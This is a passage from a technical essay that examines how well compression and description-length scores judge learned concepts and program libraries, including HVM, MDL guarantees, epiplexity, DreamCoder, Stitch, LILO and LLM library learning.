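3. Join two neighbouring chunks into a new one if a statistical test, at the 5% level, rejects the hypothesis that they are independent.
4. Find chunks that occur between the same two neighbours and group them as a variable. Store the left neighbour, the variable and the right neighbour together as a new chunk.
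5. Delete the chunks and variables that went unused.

For example, if ABC and DC both occur between A and ED, they become possible values of one variable, and HVM stores A, the variable and ED as a chunk. In a long run of the two-word message, bbca and dacb both occur between one abcd and the next, so they could form a variable too. Later rounds can build chunks and variables from earlier ones, which produces the hierarchy. HVM also arranges chunks that begin alike in a tree, so it can find the longest match without checking the whole dictionary.

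None of these steps measures description length. HVM accepts a chunk because its two parts occur together more often than chance predicts. Computing description length afterwards therefore tests HVM's concepts on a measure they were not chosen to optimize, unlike the lexicon in de Marcken's program.

The first comparison used artificial sequences from a generator that Wu and colleagues wrote. The generator starts with a few symbols and repeatedly creates either a new object, by joining existing items, or a new category of interchangeable objects. On an example sequence of 1,000 symbols, HVM needed far fewer units than HCM or LZ78, and about as many as the generator had used. This shows that HVM works on the kind of data it was designed for. The generator also follows one of HVM's restrictions, that a variable may not come first or last in a chunk.

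Natural text is a harder test. Wu and colleagues took random 1,000-character snippets from four collections: speech to and by children (CHILDES), the British National Corpus (BNC), books from Project Gutenberg, and film subtitles.

| Collection | Program | Units after parsing, per character | Negative log-likelihood | Dictionary entries per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | LZ78 | 0.38 | 2,838 | 0.34 |
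| | HCM | 0.51 | 2,784 | 0.05 |
| | HVM | 0.36 | 1,953 | 0.06 |
| BNC | LZ78 | 0.39 | 3,137 | 0.37 |
| | HCM | 0.65 | 3,592 | 0.06 |
| | HVM | 0.50 | 3,108 | 0.08 |
| Gutenberg | LZ78 | 0.39 | 3,157 | 0.37 |
| | HCM | 0.69 | 3,770 | 0.06 |
| | HVM | 0.54 | 3,253 | 0.12 |
| Subtitles | LZ78 | 0.41 | 3,395 | 0.39 |
| | HCM | 0.74 | 4,152 | 0.07 |
| | HVM | 0.63 | 3,764 | 0.07 |

Lower is better in every column. HVM's dictionary is much smaller than LZ78's on all four collections, but HVM divides the text into fewer units than LZ78 only on CHILDES. Its negative log-likelihood is lower than LZ78's only on CHILDES and the BNC, and on the BNC the difference is less than 1%. HVM uses fewer units than HCM and has a lower negative log-likelihood on all four collections, so adding variables to chunks seems to help.

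The column headings here differ from the paper's because its definitions conflict. The paper defines the compression ratio as the number of tokens before compression divided by the number after, which would be above 1 for any sequence that got shorter. The table's values are all below 1, so they must be the inverse. The paper defines the dictionary measure once as entries relative to the length of the original sequence, and once as the length of the compressed sequence divided by the number of entries. The second definition would give about 1.1 for LZ78 on CHILDES, not 0.34. An axis label in Wu and colleagues' conference slides, "N Dictionary entries per sequence unit", also supports the first.

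HVM's clearest advantage is its small dictionary, but the advantage is smaller than it seems when measured in bits. LZ78 adds an entry with every phrase, which is why its two ratios are nearly equal. Wu and colleagues rightly call many of these entries redundant, since they take up memory and would make a poor list of concepts. But the receiver rebuilds them from the message, so they don't add to its length, whereas HVM's 60 or so entries would have to be sent as part of the message.

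### What the likelihood leaves out

The negative log-likelihood comes closest to a description length. Wu and colleagues do not give its unit, but it must be bits, because natural logarithms could not produce values this large with dictionaries this small. It is the sum of −log2 P(c) over the chunks c in the parsed sequence, where P(c) is the chunk's share of all chunks.

This sum omits the bits that specify which chunk fills each variable. The appendix confirms this by giving the likelihood as a product over chunks only and measuring the uncertainty inside the variables separately, as "representation entropy". A receiver with only the counted bits would know that a variable had occurred but not which chunk filled it, so the code is lossy.

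The two-word message is an extreme case. With a template of abcd plus a slot, it consists of four uses of the same chunk, so that chunk's share is 100% and the negative log-likelihood is zero. The complete count for this template, including fillers and definitions, was 31.6 bits.

HVM's result on CHILDES is suspiciously good for the same reason. It works out to 1.95 bits per character, though the program started with no knowledge of English and processed only 1,000 characters. De Marcken's program learned from six million characters and still needed 2.09 bits per character, counting every bit required to decode the text. Speech to children is repetitive, but hardly enough to explain HVM's lower figure.

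The likelihood also leaves out the bits needed to encode the dictionary, for all three programs. On CHILDES, if a new character takes 5 bits, a real LZ78 message with 380 phrases takes about 4,600 bits, compared with 2,838 in the table and 5,000 for the plain text. If each of HCM's 50 dictionary entries takes 20 bits, 12 for two pointers to its parts and 8 for its frequency, HCM's total rises to about 3,800. HCM and LZ78 are almost equal in the table, but by this rough estimate HCM's message is about 800 bits shorter. On the other three collections, the same estimate puts both programs close to or above the length of the plain text.

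Without counting fillers, HVM would need about 3,150 bits on CHILDES, roughly 630 fewer than HCM. Naming the fillers would erase that lead if it took an average of 1.75 bits per unit of the parsed text. HVM could well stay below that, but we can't tell from the published figures. We also can't learn much about LZ78 from them, because it barely compresses texts this short.

### Recall times and new sequences

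Wu and colleagues also compared HVM with people. They asked 112 participants to memorise sequences of 12 colours and measured how long recall took. In the 40 training trials, a control group always saw the same sequence. The other group saw sequences in which nine colours stayed fixed and the other three positions each held one of three colours at random. Both groups then recalled new sequences, with the same variable colours in the same positions but a different arrangement of the fixed ones. The group that had trained with variables recalled these faster.

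For each trial, the researchers trained HVM on the earlier sequences and computed its negative log-likelihood for the next one. This correlated with recall time at R = 0.86 in training and R = 0.7 on the new sequences. The training correlation is less impressive than it looks, because people get faster with practice and almost any program that learns will assign higher probabilities to familiar sequences. The correlation on new sequences is more interesting, because both people and HVM had to apply something they had learned in training. However, HCM, which has no variables, also did better on the new sequences after training with variable colours.

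The missing fillers matter here too, because a participant has to remember them but HVM's score can leave them out. Three positions with three possible colours each hold about 4.8 bits in total.

Wu and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-2 and several Llama 2 and Llama 3 language models, with the earlier sequences in the prompt. The language models' likelihoods tracked human recall times better than HVM's did in training, but HVM's tracked them best on the new sequences. There, the language models did equally well regardless of which training they had received. These language models are old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

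In a final experiment, HVM assigned higher likelihoods to new sequences as it learned more layers of abstraction. HCM also improved with more layers but levelled off at a lower likelihood. Part of HVM's advantage must come from the scoring, because each added variable can move information out of the chunks and into fillers that the likelihood ignores. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more abstract chunks cover longer stretches of the sequence but leave more of it uncertain. Measuring how much of the improvement remains when the fillers are counted would require a lossless code.

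### Stronger opponents

De Marcken's comparison with Lempel-Ziv avoids most of these problems. He counted every bit needed to reconstruct the text, including the lexicon. On the Calgary corpus he also compared his program with PPM, a method that predicts each character from the few characters before it.

| Bits per character | Brown corpus | Calgary corpus (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| compress (LZ78) | 3.40 | 3.45 |
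| gzip (LZ77) | 3.02 | 2.51 |
| Sequitur | not tested | 2.47 |
| De Marcken's lexicon | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| PPM | not tested | 2.26 |

One entry in the lexicon shows why the amount of text matters. The word "pakistan" takes about 47 bits to define and 17 bits to point to, and it occurs ten times. Each pointer saves about 30 bits compared with spelling the word out from its parts, so the entry saves some 250 bits after subtracting its definition. In a snippet of 1,000 characters the word might occur once, and storing it would then take more bits than it saved.

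De Marcken's lexicon beat gzip on average, but gzip did better on four of the ten Calgary files (three computer programs and a console transcript). PPM did best on average, although it has no lexicon. De Marcken attributes this to his code treating neighbouring words as independent, which loses information at each boundary, whereas PPM keeps predicting across it. This seems a fair reading, and it limits what the comparison can show. A program that finds real words can still compress worse than one with no lexicon if it models the relations between words badly.

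Context-mixing compressors such as PAQ and CMIX go further than PPM by combining many models' predictions for each bit. Neural networks can also serve as compressors, as in the program NNCP, which uses one in a prequential code, so the bit count already includes the network's learning.

A language model trained beforehand is a different kind of baseline because it has learned from other data. De Marcken cites a model by Brown and colleagues that reached 1.75 bits per character on the Brown corpus, well below his 2.09. But that model was trained on almost 600 million words and would itself have been far larger than the corpus. A comparison that leaves out the model's size measures how well a program trained on other text predicts the corpus. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but a hierarchy learned from the corpus alone cannot be expected to do better.

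A win therefore means something different against each baseline. Beating a code for single characters shows that the concepts capture more than letter frequencies. Beating gzip on a long file shows that they capture more than nearby verbatim repetition, or merely that the program can refer back more than 32 kilobytes. Beating PPM or CMIX would be much stronger evidence, because these already exploit most short-range patterns, so the concepts would have to add something that local context does not supply. Beating a good neural network trained on the same data would suggest that the hierarchy comes close to the way the data were produced. I know of no reason to require this of every useful set of concepts, but it is a reasonable test of a claim to have found the structure of a domain.

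Lempel-Ziv can also be the wrong baseline for tables and networks, because it needs a sequence and they have no natural order. A compressor that reads them as text has to encode whatever order someone wrote them in. Suppose a node in a network has links to 100 of 1,000 other nodes. Listing the 100 nodes takes about 1,000 bits, but specifying the set without an order takes about 464. A program can save the difference without learning any concepts. Mohri, Riley and Suresh (2018), in *Automata and Graph Compression*, built a Lempel-Ziv variant that ignores the order of the links, and it clearly outperformed the programs gzip and compress on several data sets. For hierarchies learned from tables or networks, such a variant is the fairer baseline.

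### Shuffled data and a fair comparison

A shuffled control tests the scoring method. The experimenter puts the characters of the text in random order and repeats the whole procedure, including the learning. The shuffled text has the same letter frequencies but no words. Almost no such text can be compressed more than a few bits beyond what the letter frequencies allow, so a score that counts every bit should show almost no gain over a code for single characters. If the score still shows a large gain, it leaves some bits out. HVM might show such a gain, because its 5% test lets through about one in twenty unrelated pairs, and grouping unrelated chunks into a variable can raise the likelihood when the score doesn't count the bits needed to specify the fillers. Wu and colleagues report no shuffled control.

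The experimenter can also choose which structure to remove by shuffling. Shuffling whole words keeps each word intact but breaks up the phrases, so the compression gain that disappears came from levels above the word. In a table of animals, the experimenter can shuffle each column separately. The number of animals that fly stays the same, but flying is no longer correlated with having feathers, so a hierarchy of birds and fish should stop saving bits.

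A fair comparison between a concept hierarchy and a compressor then follows these rules:

- **Same data.** If the learner gets text without spaces or capitals, the compressor gets that text too.
- **All costs.** The total includes definitions, pointers, fillers and exceptions, and the size of any model trained on other data. The surest check is a decoder that restores the original exactly.
- **Enough data.** The totals should cover several lengths, so that readers can see whether the lead grows or shrinks as the compressor catches up.
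- **Several baselines.** These should include a code for single characters, a Lempel-Ziv compressor and at least one strong predictor such as PPM or CMIX.
- **A shuffled control.** Every program, including the compressors, should also run on shuffled copies of the data, with the same settings.

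## Compressing past data and compressing future data

A program usually learns its concepts from the same data it then uses them to compress. The concepts are more useful if they also compress later data, but compressing the old data well does not guarantee that they will.

In the earlier two-word message, for example, the flat dictionary took 36 bits in total and the one with abcd as a concept took 35.2, only 0.8 bits less. Suppose the sender now freezes both dictionaries and encodes a new word, abcdcabb. Both dictionaries need the four single letters as extra symbols. The flat dictionary then has six symbols of about 2.58 bits each, and spelling out the new word takes 20.7 bits, more than the 16 bits of plain letters. The hierarchical dictionary has seven symbols of 2.81 bits each, but the word needs only five of them, or 14.0 bits. The hierarchical dictionary therefore saves 6.6 bits over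 the flat one on every new word that starts with abcd.

Held-out compression measures how well a fixed concept set compresses data that was not used to learn it. The receiver already has the concepts, so the compressed size includes only the pointers, fillers and exceptions for the new data. The baseline should also start with what it learned from the training data, so a Lempel-Ziv compressor should keep the dictionary it built there.

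### When a short description carries over

Under some conditions, a short total code length for old data predicts a short code for new data. Suppose the data come from a source with distribution p₀, and someone chooses another code, with distribution p, before seeing the data. This code is shorter than the source's own code by k bits or more only on data x for which p(x) ≥ 2^k × p₀(x). The combined probability of all such data under p₀ is at most 2^−k times their combined probability under p, which cannot exceed one, so the chance of saving k bits or more is at most 2^−k. Grünwald and Roos call this the no-hypercompression property, and the proofs that MDL finds the right model use it.

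A learner compares many concept sets, and any of them might compress the past data well by chance. Adding the length of each set's definition to the length of the encoded data corrects for this. At most 2^30 concept sets can have 30-bit definitions, so the chance that any of them encodes the data in at least 30 + k fewer bits than the source's own code is at most 2^−k. Including the definition reduces that saving by 30 bits. If the list of models is finite and one of them describes the source correctly, MDL will eventually select the smallest correct model in most standard settings. That model is also the best one for future data from the same source, because no code beats the source's own on average.

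The protection weakens when the total omits the bits needed to specify some of the experimenter's choices. An experimenter who tries 1,000 settings of a program and reports the shortest total should add 10 bits to identify that setting. This small correction works only if the settings were fixed beforehand. If the experimenter keeps redesigning the code until the concepts look good, nobody can count the alternatives, and held-out data are the safer test.

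If every model on the list is wrong, as is probably true of most concept hierarchies, the best available model has to replace p₀ in the argument, and the inequality need not hold for it. Grünwald and Langford showed in 2007 that, with infinitely many models, MDL can keep selecting a worse model however much data arrive. With a finite list, it eventually selects the best one, but it may select a very bad one even at fairly large sample sizes. The first examples were artificial, but later work reviewed by Grünwald and Roos found the same problem in ordinary linear regression and with some real data sets. One remedy, worked out for Bayesian methods, raises each likelihood to a power that is usually below 1. In a two-part code, a power of ½ would count each bit of data as half a bit, so a concept would have to save twice as many bits of data to be included.

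### Three scores for a changing source

All these guarantees assume that the source stays the same. Suppose instead a source sends 50 ones and then 50 zeros, and the code can only learn the frequency of ones.

A final two-part code uses 6.7 bits for the number of ones and 96.3 bits for their arrangement, for a total of 103 bits. This is slightly more bits than a plain listing needs, and the total alone doesn't show why.

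A prequential code with the updating rule from earlier takes 103.7 bits. The total is nearly the same, but this code also shows where in the sequence the bits were used. The first 50 symbols took 3.7 bits and the last 50 took 100, twice as many as a plain listing of them would take.

To get a held-out score, the experimenter fits the code to the first half and freezes it. Each zero then has a probability of about 0.01 and takes 6.7 bits, so the second half takes 334 bits instead of 50. The frozen code does worse than the prequential one because it cannot adapt to the change. If the experimenter had held out a random half of the symbols instead, the code would have given ones and zeros about equal probability, and the held-out half would have taken about 50 bits, which would have hidden the change.

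A prequential score is effectively a running held-out score, since each item is new when it is predicted. It also depends on when a concept was learned. A program that discovers abcd only after the last word gets full credit for it in a final two-part score but none in a prequential one. The frozen held-out score is the most direct test of a concept set that someone means to keep using. Wu and colleagues ran this general kind of test when they evaluated HVM on new colour sequences, but their likelihood left out the fillers.

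### Choosing helpers for tasks to come

If the source changes in a regular way, a learner could choose concepts that compress the data it expects. Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested whether people do this. In their experiments, the data are programs that solve a series of tasks, and the concepts are reusable pieces called helpers. The score is again compression utility (CU), which multiplies each helper's size by the number of programs that contain it, then adds up the results. A program does not count if the helper occurs there only inside a larger helper, because the larger helper's score already includes that saving.

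Retrospective compression chooses the helpers that maximise CU on the tasks solved so far. Prospective compression uses the tasks seen so far to choose the helpers with the highest expected CU over the whole series, including future tasks. Suppose the first solution has size 7 and contains a part of size 5 that also appears in the next three solutions. After one task, the retrospective score is 7 for the whole solution and 5 for the part. Over all four tasks, the whole solution still scores 7, since no other solution uses it, and the part scores 20.

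In the Pattern Builder Task, people copied black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid. They started with six simple shapes, such as a diagonal line and the outline of a square, and changed or combined them using seven operations, such as adding, subtracting, inverting and reflecting. They could save the result of any step as a helper and use it in any later trial. Thirty participants were recruited for each of the two experiments.

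The first experiment had 14 patterns, most of which built on earlier ones. The first was a thick cross, the second added a square to it, and the third inverted the second. Looking back was a good strategy here because saving finished patterns worked well. The second experiment had 16 patterns in groups of four. Each group had a hidden part h, which the designers combined with a simple shape x in four ways: h plus x, h minus x, the overlap of h and x, and the inverse of h plus x. They also made sure that no pattern in a group was easier to build from another pattern in the group than from h. The best helper was therefore h, which never appeared as a target.

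The researchers compared people with six programs. One used no helpers, one saved only finished solutions, and one saved steps at random. All three failed to complete at least one of the two series. The other three completed both:

- a retrospective learner, built on the same principle as the program-writing system DreamCoder, which saved as many helpers per task as people did on average
- the language model GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, which wrote Python functions and could reuse them
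- the same language model with the earlier tasks in its prompt

People built 92% of the patterns correctly in the first experiment and 82% in the second. In both, they needed about four steps per pattern, compared with about nine operations to build the same patterns from the basic shapes alone. The number of steps stayed roughly level as the patterns became more complex.

The researchers scored each library by its CU on the full series. The upper reference was the set of helpers that a retrospective learner would choose if it already knew all the solutions. In the first experiment, people and the retrospective learner both came close to this reference, and the human helpers scored higher than the language model's. In the second, people again came close, but the retrospective learner and both versions of the language model scored lower.

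This is good evidence that people do more than compress past solutions, but weaker evidence that they predict future tasks. Hernandez Cano and colleagues did not build a learner that predicts future tasks, so nobody knows whether one would choose the same helpers that people did. A simple preference for medium-sized, reusable parts might produce the same result. The language model was meant to stand in for such biases, but one model at a low setting represents few of the possible ones.

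The human library also pooled the helpers that participants created most often. This filters out individual mistakes, and perhaps no single person had a library that good. The number of participants behind the results is also unclear. The main text gives 30 per experiment, but according to an appendix, four were excluded from one experiment and five from the other for not engaging with the task, leaving 26 and 25.

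### Reusable edits on unseen reasoning

A different kind of held-out test measures how well abstract patterns carry over to new text from the same source. In *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) shorten the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer, so that other models can learn to reason more briefly. Their program replaces names, numbers and formulas with slots, so that "4 boxes contain 6 pencils each" becomes a template that also fits other objects and amounts. It can then group templates with similar wording. Each template or group gets one rule for which words to delete, and the program applies that rule wherever the template fits.

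They learned the rules on 80% of the documents and applied them to the other 20%. The test used reasoning about school-level word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. In a separate test on GSM8K with 1,500 rules, they trained a model on the shortened reasoning and measured how often it answered correctly.

| Kind of rule | Tokens saved on new GSM8K text (100 rules) | Tokens saved on new MATH text (100 rules) | GSM8K accuracy after training (1,500 rules) |
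|---|---|---|---|
| Literal strings | 1.66% | 0.37% | 91.13% |
| Abstract patterns | 13.19% | 17.07% | 87.71% |
| Abstract patterns, grouped | 22.61% | 24.55% | 85.14% |

Abstract patterns fit far more of the new text than literal patterns do. But the savings are not compression gains, because the deletion is lossy and a receiver could not restore the deleted words. The program applies the rule to keep or delete each word that matches the template, and it drops words without a match. It keeps any slot that it cannot match with confidence, so most slot contents survive and count towards the length.

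The held-out test also did not check whether the shortened reasoning still led to the right answer. The original answer is attached to the end of each training example regardless. The accuracy figures suggest that something useful was lost. The model scored 91.13% with its full reasoning, and training on text shortened by literal strings left this unchanged. Training with abstract patterns made the model's own reasoning 16% shorter but lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Grouping the patterns made it 46% shorter and lowered accuracy by 6 points. A version that rewrites the text instead of deleting words scored 89.84% with reasoning 38% shorter.

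The comparison with literal strings is also less one-sided than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues tested another lossless method, Supertoken, which merges frequent token sequences into single new tokens. From the ratios they report, 100 merges reduced the token count by about 15% on GSM8K, more than the ungrouped abstract patterns did, and by about 10% on MATH. The literal strings in the table probably did badly because they had to cover whole sentences or clauses, which seldom recur word for word. Token counts slightly overstate Supertoken's savings, though, because each token takes more bits to encode when the vocabulary is larger.

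These results are for a stable source, meaning that the new documents came from the same problem sets and model as the old ones. The researchers built a separate set of rules for each combination of problem set and model. How well the rules would work on another kind of text is still unknown.

### Epiplexity

Neither a total description length nor a held-out score separates the structure in data from the noise. Finzi and colleagues try to separate them with a quantity they call epiplexity. Consider all programs P that assign probabilities to data X and run within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimises

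|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the source. This is a two-part code with a time limit. The epiplexity of the data is the first part, |P*|. The second part is the time-bounded entropy, the information that remains unpredictable to an observer with that much computing power.

Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program just treats every sequence as equally likely. Endless repetitions of 01 have little of either. The output of a good pseudorandom generator shows how epiplexity differs from Kolmogorov complexity. A short program prints it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but an observer with limited time who doesn't know the generator's secret starting value cannot tell it from coin tosses. For that observer, the output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

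Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers train neural networks instead. The simplest estimate adds up, over the training data, how much worse each prediction made during training was than the finished network's prediction. For the eight tosses 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, the prequential code took 6.3 bits. The final probabilities, 0.83 for a one and 0.17 for a zero, would encode the same tosses in 4.4 bits, so this method assigns about 1.8 bits to the model. The estimate is not rigorous, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A slower method gives an actual code for the network. The simple estimate is typically several times larger than the slower method's result, though the two usually rank data sets in a similar order.

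The time limit does fix one fault in the ideal of the shortest description. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that repeatedly change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Some rules produce gliders, small patterns that move along the row and collide in regular ways. With unlimited time, the shortest description of such data is the rule and the starting row, which contains no concept of a glider. An observer without enough computing power to simulate every step has to predict the outcome from larger patterns, and for that observer, including gliders in the description saves more bits than it adds. Finzi and colleagues found signs of this in networks trained on one such rule. The measured epiplexity rose with computing power up to a threshold, then dropped abruptly when step-by-step simulation became feasible.

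But epiplexity is used to compare data sets at a fixed level of computing power, with more structure counting as better, whereas MDL is used to find the best model of a fixed data set. Epiplexity therefore cannot be used to tell which of two concept sets is better. Giving a higher score to the dictionary with longer definitions would not solve this, since useless entries also lengthen the definitions.

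Epiplexity might predict which data help a learner acquire something it can use elsewhere. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final board first. The games with the board first were harder to predict, and so compressed less well, but had higher epiplexity. After further training, the network trained on them did about as well as the other at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging who was ahead.

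Evidence beyond chess is still thin. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on each of five kinds of text and tested it on seven tasks. Epiplexity correlated with average accuracy at r = 0.88, but with only five points the p-value was 0.05. They then used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose data during training. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 43.3%, against 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% with no selection. For a model a tenth that size, it beat the earlier method by 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

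Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built a case in which the amount of structure is misleading. Each training sequence has 64 tokens, with a long background followed by six tokens containing a small question and its answer. In data set A, the background is highly regular, but the answer follows from the question in only 10% of sequences. In data set B, the background is less regular, and the answer follows in 95%. Li trained the same small network on each data set, then tested how well its internal features predicted the answer when the background had changed.

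A scored higher than B on Li's measure of structure in all three runs. B had higher test accuracy in two of them, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and the two were almost equal in the third. When Li gave both data sets equally informative questions, the difference in structure remained, but the average difference in accuracy nearly disappeared.

Li's measure, however, is essentially how well the trained network predicts new sequences of the same kind, not epiplexity. Very repetitive data can do well on this measure while having little epiplexity, so the experiment is stronger evidence against plain compression as a guide to usefulness than against epiplexity. But neither takes the task into account, so the underlying problem applies to both.

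Held-out compression has the same weakness. In Li's sequences, the answer carries at most one bit, and the background takes up 58 of the 64 tokens. A concept set could therefore save many bits on new sequences without helping to predict any of the answers. One could instead count only the bits needed for the answer given the rest of the sequence, as the conditional version of epiplexity does. But then someone has to decide which part of the data is the answer, and the main appeal of compression was that it didn't require choosing a task.

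## Whether shorter descriptions go with useful or human-like concepts

Anyone who chooses a task can test whether the concepts that compress best also help most with it. A positive result would not show that these are the concepts people use. For example, "of the" is a useful unit for compressing English, although no dictionary lists it, and "aunt" saves no space as a unit in a book that uses the word only once.

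The model with the shorter total description does not always predict new data better, even though prediction is the task closest to compression. De Marcken held back the last tenth of each document in the Brown corpus and learned two lexicons from the rest, using slightly different rules for creating words. The smaller lexicon, with 30,347 words, compressed the training text to 2.12 bits per character, and the larger, with 42,668 words, compressed it to 2.19. On the held-back text the larger lexicon did better, with 1.97 bits against 2.04. Its extra words probably saved fewer bits on the training text than their definitions took up, and a held-out score doesn't count definitions.

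### Choosing functions by compression

Most of the evidence about usefulness comes from program libraries, sets of reusable functions that a system learns from tasks it has solved. DreamCoder, which Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, starts with a few basic functions and a collection of tasks, each specified by examples of input and output. In its wake phase it searches for programs that solve the tasks with the current library. In its sleep phase it looks for pieces that several solutions share, and adds a piece to the library if that reduces the total

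L(library) + Σ L(program | library).

*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives the objective in this form, a two-part code with the solved programs as the data. Wong, Ellis and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) how DreamCoder measures the two terms. Every function in the library has a probability, and a program's length is the sum of −log P over the functions in it. The library's length is the combined size of its functions times a constant, λ. The experimenter sets λ, which controls how much a new concept adds to the total length.

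Their running example is a language for drawing. The program for a large hexagon repeats two steps: draw a line of length 3, then turn by a sixth of a full circle. DreamCoder could turn this into a function that takes the number of sides and always draws them at length 3, or into one that takes both the number of sides and their length. A programmer would probably want the general version. But suppose ten of the solved tasks are polygons with sides of length 3, and stating a length takes 3 bits. Using the general function for these tasks then takes 30 more bits than using the narrow one, so compression favours the narrow one until enough polygons of other sizes turn up. DreamCoder chooses functions that shorten programs it has already found, whereas people in the Pattern Builder experiments of Hernandez Cano and colleagues often saved parts that became useful only later.

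Wong and colleagues' version of DreamCoder also receives a short description of each task, such as "large six gon", and learns which words go with which functions. Because "gon" recurs with polygons of every size, the system favours a general polygon function. To test the libraries alone, they had a plain search try to solve new tasks without descriptions. According to the results reprinted in *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023), this search solved none of the drawing tasks with the basic functions, 41% with DreamCoder's best library and 62% with the best library learned with descriptions. For tasks about scenes of coloured objects, the figures were 28%, 54% and 93%. Compressing programs produced useful functions, but taking the descriptions into account produced better ones.

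Later systems search for shared functions more efficiently. *babble* (2022) measures size by the number of nodes in the programs' syntax trees, where each function or argument is a node. In its introductory example, one function for scaled polygons reduces three drawing programs from 208 nodes to 72. Stitch, which Bowers and colleagues published in 2023, picks the function f that minimises

|f| + Σ |program rewritten with f|.

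Stitch uses branch-and-bound search, which discards a whole family of candidate functions as soon as even the best of them could not save more than the best function found so far. Grand and colleagues report that Stitch runs 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression step.

### Do compressed libraries solve more tasks?

Grand and colleagues built LILO, which combines Stitch with language models. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, proposes solutions from task descriptions, and a second search tries programs systematically. Stitch then compresses the successful programs into a library, and another language model gives each new function a name and a short explanation. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparison between versions is still informative. The table gives the average percentage of new tasks solved over three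 runs.

| System | Editing strings | Scenes | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and systematic search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Language model with unnamed library | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model with named library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LILO (language model, systematic search, named library) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

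LILO did best in all three domains, but most of its lead over the language model alone on scenes came from the systematic search. The fairer comparison is with the version that has both kinds of search but no library. LILO beat that version by less than half a point on strings and scenes and by 11 points on drawings, where LILO's results had a standard deviation of 22 points between runs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with task descriptions written by people, LILO led by 13 points on drawings and trailed by 0.9 points on strings. Its 1.6-point lead on scenes was smaller than the variation between its own runs. The library probably helped with drawings, but there is little sign that it helped with strings or scenes.

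The language model solved fewer tasks when its prompt included the library without names. Stitch labels its functions fn_42, fn_43 and so on, and adding these to the prompt lowered the success rate by 23 points on strings, 3 on scenes and 11 on drawings. (The paper gives the drop on strings as 30.6, which is the difference between the best runs.) Names and explanations recovered 10 points on strings and 2 on scenes, but none on drawings. Even with them, the model solved fewer tasks than it did without the library.

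Renaming a function from fn_42 to vowel_regex doesn't change the description length that Stitch minimises, because the function's definition and uses stay the same. But the name made a clear difference to a language model, which has learned from human code what a function called vowel_regex is likely to do. A concept's usefulness therefore depends partly on who uses it, which description length doesn't measure.

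The libraries were much more valuable to a search that ignores names. Grand and colleagues froze each system's final library and ran only the systematic search, with no descriptions and a fixed time limit. With the basic functions, it solved 22% of the string tasks, 29% of the scene tasks and 1% of the drawings. DreamCoder's library raised this to 42%, 92% and 31%, and LILO's to 64%, 93% and 41%. This is the best evidence in the study that compression finds useful concepts. It does not show that compression finds better concepts than another rule would, because Stitch built all the learned libraries, including DreamCoder's. The libraries differ because of the programs Stitch compressed.

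Grand and colleagues tried one alternative to Stitch, showing GPT-4 solved programs and asking it for reusable functions. Only 998 of GPT-4's 5,250 proposals were valid expressions, and most of those were trivial. Rewriting the programs with Stitch's functions made them 1.5 to 3.5 times shorter, while GPT-4's functions left their length almost unchanged. These figures don't count the length of the function library itself. The researchers judged GPT-4's functions unlikely to help and never used them to solve tasks, so the experiment shows that GPT-4 was bad at compressing programs, but not that functions that compress less are less useful.

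### Libraries that go unused

Other systems let a language model choose the library entries. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two such systems for mathematics, both reported to be more accurate than earlier methods. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, which are small proved statements that later proofs can use. About 6% of them appeared in the prompt for the final attempt at a solved problem, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE stores Python functions. In a rerun on 3,201 competition problems, it learned 15 functions, and correct solutions reused them three times in total.

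Removing reuse made little difference to LEGO-Prover, which solved one problem fewer, out of 12, when each problem had its own library. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects tested, significantly so in two. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues attribute the original gains to retrying failed steps and taking a majority vote among many solutions. They also suspect that the competition problems are too varied for a library to help, since the standard Python packages already contain most of what the problems have in common.

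These results are evidence against letting a language model fill a library, but not against compression. In both systems, the model adds entries that might help later, before anyone knows whether they will recur. Description length takes into account how often an entry is reused, which an accuracy score does not. A lemma that occurs in only one proof takes bits to define and saves none, so a system that stored only what shortened its solved proofs would have kept almost nothing.

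In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) repeated the study of LEGO-Prover with the then-newer models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. No lemma appeared word for word in two successful proofs. They also looked for looser reuse by measuring how much of a lemma one would have to delete or replace to find it inside a proof. Lemmas from the prompt resembled single proofs more than other lemmas did, so the models were using them. But these lemmas were no more likely than the others to resemble two different proofs.

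One LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing as an attempt by a simpler method without a library, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover solved 29% of a sample of problems and the simpler method solved 23% when both had the same number of attempts. When both had the same computing budget, LEGO-Prover solved 24% and the simpler method solved 23%.

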